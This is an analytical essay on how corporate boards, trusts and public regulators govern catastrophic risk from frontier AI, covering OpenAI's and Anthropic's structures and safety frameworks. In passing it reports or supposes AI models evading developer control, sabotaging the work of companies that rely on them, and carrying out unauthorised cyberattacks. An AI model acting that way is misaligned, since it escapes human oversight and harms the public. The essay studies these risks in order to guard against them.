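# Government's role in AI safety before public regulation of catastrophic risk is in place

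## Company oversight and public oversight of catastrophic AI risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and the best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies still largely decide for themselves how long to test a model, when to release it and which dangers would justify withholding it. Those decisions can affect many people who have no dealings with the companies, because a frontier model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

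Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company, whose interests its directors must serve and who can replace them. Public governance is oversight by authorities that have legal powers and are accountable to and funded by someone other than the company. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita warned in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even the most creative corporate structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda). He allowed that good corporate governance could help in a transitional phase, but argued that government should quickly take up what he called its inevitable role in AI safety.

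Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as catastrophic. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere does not count. Many researchers worry about much larger disasters, and some worry about human extinction.

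### What a board decides, and why the task fell to companies

The *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), published by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the standard international text on how companies should run themselves. The text, which ministers revised in 2023, describes corporate governance as the relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and other stakeholders, and as the structure through which the company sets its objectives and monitors its performance. The State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* governs the for-profit arms of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under this law, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who choose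 the chief executive and can dismiss her.

*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide to its corporate law, says that directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which rules out self-dealing, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. If directors meet both duties, the courts apply the business judgment rule and decline to second-guess their decisions. Under these rules, releasing a dangerous model is a business decision like any other unless another law forbids it.

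The same deference protects a cautious board. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, directors of even an ordinary corporation are largely safe from suit when they weigh the interests of people other than shareholders. That permission is explicit in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance returns against a stated public purpose. The board of a Delaware company may therefore spend shareholders' money on safety, but it does not have to spend much, and outsiders who would suffer from an accident have no right to sue over how the directors balance these interests.

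AI companies became the first line of oversight by default. They build the models, so they are the first to find out what a model can do, and legislators in the United States were slow to give the task to anyone else. When California legislated in 2025, its legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what safeguards it then requires. They also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. At the federal level, companies have kept the lead role even though alarm has grown much stronger. AP's news report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) says that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, yet President Trump was still encouraging "self-policing".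 It also reports that the accord he and the industry's leaders had signed in September was voluntary, and that Congress had several bills before it but no agreement on their core ideas.

### The gap between private and social incentives

Self-policing might fall short even when a board is competent and honest. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 4 billion dollars and lowers the probability of a 10 trillion dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × 10 trillion, or 10 billion dollars, which exceeds the cost by 6 billion. But the company is worth 1 trillion dollars and cannot lose more than that in a disaster. Its own expected benefit is therefore 0.001 × 1 trillion, or 1 billion dollars, so paying for the measure would leave its shareholders 3 billion dollars worse off.

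A measure that cuts the probability of disaster by Δp is worth Δp × H to society, where H is the total harm, but only Δp × V to the company, where V is what the company has to lose. With the figures above, any measure that cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points and costs between 1 and 10 billion dollars is worth its price to society but not to shareholders. A measure that costs 4 billion dollars would have to cut the probability by 0.4 points for the company to break even, but by only 0.04 points for society to do so. Heavier damages after a disaster would not help, because the company would already have lost everything and could not pay them.

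The example is crude because it leaves out other incentives. Customers may pay more for a model they trust, and directors care about their own lives and reputations. Because a company can pay for small accidents in full, it also has reason to take precautions against them that help against large ones. Together, these incentives would have to be worth 3 billion dollars to change the decision in the example. Competition discourages caution, since a developer that stops to run extra tests may lose customers to one that does not. In his case for regulation, the legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that leading laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace their rivals whatever the social consequences, and that they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

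### Tallarita's argument, premise by premise

If an ordinary board will underspend on safety, a company could try to build an unusual one. Tallarita accepts that a control structure can shield a safety purpose from the profit motive, at least for a time. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (Tallarita, 2024) argues that the leading laboratories correctly saw that nobody in a conventional company can effectively enforce a social purpose, and that investors press the board to give it up. That is why OpenAI put a nonprofit in control, why Anthropic gave a trust the right to appoint directors, and why DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 came with a promise of an ethics board. A company that is serious about its social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives.

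The second premise is Tallarita's expectation that investors will seldom provide the enormous sums frontier models need without asking for control rights and getting them. He bases this on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, explains the theory with the example of a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and whose owner signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine's owner may keep delivering the dirty coal, which is cheaper to dig, and can demand a high price for switching to clean coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the outset, he could order the mine's manager to dig the cleaner coal and replace her if she refused. Hart calls the right to decide what a contract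 leaves open the residual control right, and holds that owning something means having this right.

Like the power plant, an investor in a start-up cannot list in advance every decision that might cost him money, so he asks for voting rights. Hart cites a study of venture capital deals by Kaplan and Strömberg, in which investors often gained control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below an agreed level. Those were ordinary technology companies with no safety mission, but an AI laboratory that raises money on such terms may also lose control of its decisions in a bad year, when safety spending looks most expendable.

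Tallarita thinks founders cannot write a contract tight enough to stop investors from undoing a company's safety purpose. A contract can forbid particular transactions, such as a sale of assets to a for-profit firm, but it cannot specify how to judge the character of the next director or when to dismiss a chief executive. A company bound that tightly also could not compete at the frontier. Directors therefore need some discretion, and someone has to hold them to their mission. For a nonprofit, that is usually a state attorney general with too few staff and too many other duties.

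In a June 2024 review of the original article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Matteo Gatti sets out two further steps in this argument. First, even a perfect ban on profit-seeking would fail in the market, because investors would put their money into rivals that were vaguer about their intentions. Second, a rival could get what is valuable in the constrained company without buying it, by hiring its people, who would then do the same work without the constraints.

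Tallarita calls the result "amoral drift", a term from Hart and his fellow economist Luigi Zingales. The Harvard Law Review chapter describes how Hart and Zingales think it happens in a company with many small shareholders. A bidder offers a good price and plans to raise profits by dropping the company's social commitments. Each shareholder knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have preferred the commitments to stay. Directors who want to keep their posts foresee this and drop the commitments first. A privately held laboratory faces no such bidder, but the chapter argues that similar pressure comes from employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits. If that is right, a structure that only weakens shareholders does not protect the laboratory's commitments from that pressure.

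The third premise, that the asset can be controlled, raises a problem specific to AI. Corporate governance deals with events that no contract covers by giving the owner or the board the residual control right, which is the right to decide what to do. This works only if the asset can be controlled. Tallarita warns that if the AI "becomes uncontrollable", the board will find it is too late to shut it down. Hart's lecture describes a milder version of this problem, in which the power plant gains little by buying the mine if the mine's manager is irreplaceable, since she can still refuse to cooperate. With an uncontrollable AI, the board has no one to bargain with or replace, so its right to decide is worthless.

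Tallarita concludes from these premises that society needs extraordinary legal controls "of the kind used to regulate nuclear proliferation or biohazard". In the meantime, he wants the companies to disclose their ownership, executive pay and major contracts to the public, as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the power and a strong motive to enforce the mission. He would also like directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He thinks the best hope for private governance, if there is one, is to make safety profitable, but he admits that there may be no reliable way to do this.

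### How far the argument reaches

The third premise concerns only loss of control. If a model helps a terrorist with a weapon, its developer can still withdraw the model, unless someone has already copied its weights, the numbers on which it runs. The case for public governance of misuse therefore rests mainly on the incentive gap and pressure from investors.

The premise may also undermine the case for public oversight, because a regulator's order to switch off an uncontrollable system would fail for the same reason as the board's. Unlike a single company, a government can bind every developer in its territory, so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones. It can also consider the full 10 trillion dollars of harm in the example, where a board considers only 1 trillion. Both advantages are useful only if the government acts before control is lost. Controls on nuclear material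 and dangerous pathogens do act early, by restricting who may hold them, so the comparison is apt with respect to timing.

It is less apt in other respects, and the free-market think tank R Street rejects its international form outright. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls a worldwide regulatory authority for AI unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries continue development. It accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. The objection applies to a global agency and to bans that need every country's consent. It is much weaker against a government supervising companies on its own soil, which is what Tallarita mainly asks for, though a national regulator will also face the argument that strict domestic rules help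 foreign rivals.

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, instead challenge the first premise. They agree that people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too little, but add that such guardians, who answer to nobody, may also do too much and so damage both the investors and the mission. They favour a clause that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. That may well make the company more stable, but it returns final control to investors, who are the source of the trouble according to Tallarita's second premise. On either view, the protection a company can build for itself looks weak.

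In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly, current and former OpenAI employees doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The signatories had a cause to promote, but they had also worked inside the best-known of those structures. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware and so unlikely to be hostile to corporations, stresses that external regulation of AI remains important and warns against letting companies undermine it.

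Gatti argues more generally that boards with broad discretion serve investors tolerably well because pay, takeovers and the capital markets all push managers to do so, while nothing comparable pushes them towards a social goal. The alternative is to write more specific obligations into the company's constitution, but the lawyers who draft it work for managers and investors, and no one involved represents society. A legislature is the obvious body to do that.

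### When public governance counts as mature

Tallarita's claim that corporate governance can serve for a transitional phase is hard to test without some idea of when the phase ends. It makes sense to speak of such a phase while frontier AI can cause catastrophic harm and public authorities lack the knowledge, rules and powers to oversee it. The phase ends in a jurisdiction when a public authority there passes five tests.

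1. **It can see the risk.** The authority learns what new models can do, and hears of serious incidents, early enough to act. It tests models itself or receives reports that developers must make. Reading what companies choose to publish is not enough.
2. **It has standards.** A public text states which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they call for, and a developer cannot loosen it alone.
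3. **It can check compliance.** People who answer to the authority can examine models, records and security, and a developer that misleads them pays for it.
4. **It can stop a dangerous model.** The authority has the legal power to delay a release, order a correction or halt the use of a model, and can use it within days. Since the power is worthless once control has gone, it has to cover models that a company is still training or running only on its own premises.
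5. **It can last.** A statute, a secure budget and enough expert staff allow the authority to survive a change of government and to withstand the companies it supervises.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, has a stricter standard than the five tests. In its model of comprehensive oversight, the US government would track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of the models, and would also license the models' spread. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* adds that new federal legislation on this scale may be many months or even years away, so government will have to rely on powers it already has. The five tests do not require licensing. An authority could pass the fourth with a power to intervene case by case, if it learned of the danger in time.

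Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. Expert testers who cannot delay a release depend on the developer's goodwill, and a minister with emergency powers but no information is likely to use them too late or on the wrong model. An authority may also be ready for some dangers but not others. For example, it might be able to judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, a hazard in which governments have decades of expertise, but have no accepted way to tell whether a model would evade its developer's control.

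## Boards, trusts and benefit corporations

Until a public authority passes those five tests, whoever controls the developer's board decides whether to withhold a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give that control to people who gain nothing from a release. Tallarita doubts that such arrangements can last when a company needs money. Since he first wrote, OpenAI has renegotiated its structure with two state attorneys general and Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which provides some evidence on whether he was right.

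### OpenAI's nonprofit board and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation without owners. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. If they neglected that duty, the officials best placed to take them to court were the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

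Donations could not pay for the computing power that large models need. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped each investor's profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft, which committed about 13 billion dollars over the next four years, had no seat on the board.

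On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft heard of the decision only minutes before the public did. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.

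Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

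The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It attributed the dispute to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. The episode is good evidence that a board with full legal control can lose a dispute with its own staff, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors could point to a specific danger.

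### What the attorneys general obtained

Investors soon asked OpenAI to become a more ordinary company. Those who put in 6.6 billion dollars in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank reserved the right to halve a planned investment of up to 40 billion dollars if OpenAI did not restructure. This roughly fits Tallarita's second premise, that large investors will not leave control with somebody else for long.

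In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It withdrew that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a different version in October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received all further profit once investors had reached their caps, whereas it now receives about 26 per cent of profit unless the warrant pays out.

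The two attorneys general secured several conditions on control in return for not objecting. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order a halt to a model's release even where the company's own rules would permit it. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

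The duty to consider only the mission is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty. The weak point is the overlap between the two boards, which had almost the same members at the time of the deal, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, do not also serve on the company's board.

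The October 2025 agreement may not be final either. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed in November 2026, but observers expected it to follow. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, and no one else outside the company has a clear right to.

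### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose a different structure from OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic explained in 2023 that this form permits directors to weigh the public interest but gives them no incentive to do so, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder with no interest in profit.

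Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust has places for five trustees and holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect some of the company's directors. It was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits.

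By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. Because the Trust had not filled the seat, it had for the moment given up its majority, leaving three directors it had chosen and three elected by stockholders. The company's charter lets the chief executive break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

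Who the trustees are also matters. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had direct expertise in how AI might escape control. Only one of the five, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed to go public. The others by then were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading them, but they will need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

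Morley and his co-authors list three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can amend it together. The trustees and the directors could also amend it until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this route a failsafe in case an untried design goes wrong, and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew.

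Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts that majority at 75 per cent of the voting power from September 2023 to November 2025, so holders of a little over a quarter of the votes could have blocked a change. The count left out non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. The 75 per cent vote was one of two alternatives, and the other was a combination of majorities among the founders and the preferred stockholders. According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 contained no override. He infers that the provision must be in the trust agreement, which was not then public.

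### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic completed its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, raising 81.3 billion dollars, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the shares closed the first day at 97.17 dollars.

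The Trust remained in place after the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, provides that the Trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, but has no vote on other stockholder matters. The prospectus also introduced a second centre of control, a company belonging to the seven co-founders. Its single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

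According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Together the seven own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity, but Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

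The founders' departure would therefore strengthen the Trust, since no other holder would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so new stockholders cannot quickly replace the stockholder-elected directors. Even if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the public benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

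The founders also have influence over board nominations. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that independent directors must handle nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. She is the company's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose first two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

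Meta has no guardian of this kind. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns shares with ten votes each, which give him about 60 per cent of the votes with a much smaller share of the equity. He can therefore choose every director, and nobody can change the arrangement against his will. The directors owe the ordinary duties to the company and its stockholders, who can sue over a breach. Zuckerberg could hold back a dangerous model at once without investors being able to overrule him, but no director could stop him for long if he decided to release it. Anthropic's founders have similar control over the general vote but choose only a minority of the board, and any protection the Trust adds comes from that difference.

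### Whether stockholders can overrule the Trust

The Trust's critics long regarded the failsafe as its main flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could act against the stockholders' wishes. If investors can dissolve the Trust whenever it costs them money, directors have little reason to listen to it.

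Fried and Reiter see the same power as an advantage, and Fortune reports that they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because of it. Whether they are right depends on who makes up the supermajority. Before the listing, a 75 per cent threshold already protected the Trust unless voting stockholders were nearly united, and the largest corporate investors had few votes.

Since the listing, the danger of the Trust being overruled has come from insiders rather than investors. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can now overrule it together. The employees vote through another special class, Class E, which counts only on certain matters and gives them votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They seem more sympathetic voters than venture capitalists. But the Trust is most needed when the founders want to release something they should not, and the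 founders are one of the two groups whose votes can overrule it.

The trustees' ordinary power is also slow. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can only replace directors, who must then outvote their colleagues. The trustees do receive advance notice of certain steps, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and they can try to stop such a step through their directors. This is useful against a planned transaction, but less so against a release that the company has prepared for months and the trustees learn about in the last week of preparation.

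Outsiders have no legal way to make the trustees act. The trust agreement lets the company enforce the Trust's terms in court, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. One critic, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, at first feared that this arrangement was a loophole. An adviser told him that it is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break their own rules, though he had not verified this.

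### Staff who leave and money that is already spent

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reversed the decision five days later because the company's employees could take their skills to Microsoft, which was ready to pay them. This fits Gatti's point that a rival can get what is valuable in a company by hiring its people. No charter can forbid this, since employees are free to resign.

The result was not inevitable. The directors gave almost no reasons in public, had no successor ready and acted days before many employees expected a large payment. A board that published evidence of a specific danger might keep the support of staff who joined because they cared about safety. But Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires on paper, as Gulf News reports, so a long delay would now cost many of them a lot of money, and their loyalty to the mission has not yet been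 tested against such a loss.

Investors have lost some of their power to punish a cautious board by leaving. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange can sell them to another investor but cannot get the money back from the company. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about 131 billion dollars in June 2026, and the company expected to raise roughly another 79 billion from the listing. Hart's theory would expect new investors to demand control when a company needs their money to survive a bad year, but Anthropic could survive one without asking them.

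Anthropic's cloud contracts give the whole company a strong reason to keep selling. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reports that Anthropic must pay around 450 billion dollars for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly 800 billion. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, comes to 45 billion dollars a year, much of which the company owes whether or not it releases a model. About half of the 450 billion is due to Google and Amazon. They have hardly any votes, but the Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift identifies suppliers with a stake in future profits as a source of pressure.

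### How far missions have drifted

The record since 2019 mostly supports Tallarita. OpenAI started without investors, then took them on with capped profits, and later removed the cap. Only the attorneys general kept its nonprofit in control. Elon Musk's company xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and gave up that status about a year later without announcing it. Both companies made these changes while raising more money than their founders had planned for.

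Anthropic's formal structure has held, and the dispute is about the company's conduct. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do, and calls its governance opaque. thezvi, who is friendlier to the company, still finds that its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has to reassure buyers in its prospectus, so the tone is a poor guide to what the board would do. The prospectus also warns that the public benefit purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. That warning protects the directors, because investors who bought shares after reading it will find it hard to complain about a delay.

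On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as necessary and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made the promise publicly and is the person best placed to keep it, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

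The benefit corporation's legal duty is only a little easier to enforce. Delaware lets stockholders sue over how directors balance competing interests if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars, whichever is less. In a company worth 1.5 trillion dollars, 2 per cent is 30 billion. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the holding needed to sue from 30 billion dollars to 2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a charitable foundation could afford.

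A suit would be much harder to win than to bring, because courts defer to informed and disinterested directors here too, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. A board that released a model after a week of testing and a favourable memo from its own engineers would probably pass. The duty is more likely to protect a cautious board from its investors than to make a reckless board cautious. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, so they would find it harder to defend a release by pointing to its revenue, but there too an attorney general would probably have to bring the case.

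### Proposals to strengthen the structures

Some improvements need no new law. loops recommends that Anthropic publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. The Trust could also fill its vacant seats promptly and hire its own technical staff, whom the company could not dismiss, so that the trustees would not have to rely on management's account of what a model can do. The chief executive could promise in advance not to organise resistance if the board or the Trust tried to remove him, and could ask employees to make the same promise. Given OpenAI's experience, these promises may be more useful than another clause in the charter.

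Legislators could go further and create a company form with two boards, one to run the business and one to guard against catastrophic risk. German company law already separates management from oversight. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints its members and can dismiss them for good cause. No one may sit on both boards. Certain transactions need the supervisory board's consent. If it refuses, the management board can appeal to the shareholders, who need three-quarters of the votes to override the refusal.

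In an AI company, the second board might have to approve the training or release of any model above a certain level of capability. It would have its own budget and evaluators, and its members would owe a duty only to the people at risk. OpenAI's safety and security committee is a partial example, since it can halt a release and its chair does not sit on the company's board. A statute could require every frontier developer to have such a board and prevent investors from negotiating it away, which no company can do on its own.

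A company with two boards can still fail to notice trouble. The German payments company Wirecard had both, but its supervisory board did not uncover the fraud that led to the company's collapse in 2020, when 1.9 billion euros turned out not to exist. A safety board that learned about models only from their developers would be no better placed to find problems. Members chosen by the company may also be too friendly to it, while a board chosen by the government would begin to resemble a regulator inside the company.

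### What a guardian can do while the law catches up

In the interim period, these structures can help most by delaying a model's release. Directors who do not fear losing their seats can hold a model back for weeks or months while engineers fix a fault or a public authority examines it. Anthropic has enough cash to cover such a delay, and its founders could not lose a general vote over it. OpenAI's committee has the explicit power to order one. Whether the delay lasts depends on the staff and on what competitors do.

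A protected board is also freer to admit bad news. Tallarita wanted AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and Anthropic now has to. It already warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and it can be sued if the prospectus misleads investors. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so it applies to a hidden danger only if the danger would also affect the share price.

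Such a board can accept regulation that a board under pressure from investors would fight. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 before it became law, although the bill would impose duties on the company. Its competitors would face the same duties, so the endorsement was not purely a sacrifice.

A trust or nonprofit that governs an AI company has no power over the company's competitors. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company, but will not slow development on its own. It wants the whole industry to slow down together. The prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and warns that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The trustees could elect directors who disagreed and were willing to stop, but Meta or OpenAI could still build the same model.

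## Safety rules that companies write for themselves

Directors who are free to hold back a dangerous model still need a way to tell which models are dangerous. Since 2023 the leading developers have tried to decide this in advance by writing safety frameworks. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company tests each new model for them. If a model has a listed capability, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the company is supposed to put certain safeguards in place before release, and sometimes before further training. Someone inside the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

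The decision to waive or rewrite a safety rule matters most, because a company that can make that decision itself is bound by the rule only for as long as it wants to be. The two best-known frameworks are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In 2026, each company announced that it had reached a threshold that had seemed remote a year or two earlier.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the first version of the company's rules. The April 2025 revision, titled *Preparedness Framework*, was still in use in November 2026. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each field, a model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,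 which is far above California's threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars.

OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. The company's leadership decides and may reject the advice, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change, and to make it only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

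OpenAI narrowed the scope of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague because it refers to automation, and a model might make human hackers much more dangerous before it automates their work. The post also called the Critical threshold extremely high, but OpenAI had a model at that level less than a year and a half later.

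### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. The next concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Another covers AI that companies rely on so heavily that it could plausibly sabotage their work and make a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers AI that automates research, especially AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if AI can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities start to improve at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

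For each threshold, Anthropic sets out both its own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic believes that once AI automates research, every developer should be able to make a strong case that even a team backed by a major state could not steal its models or misuse them for a catastrophe. It believes developers should also guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced would be safe.

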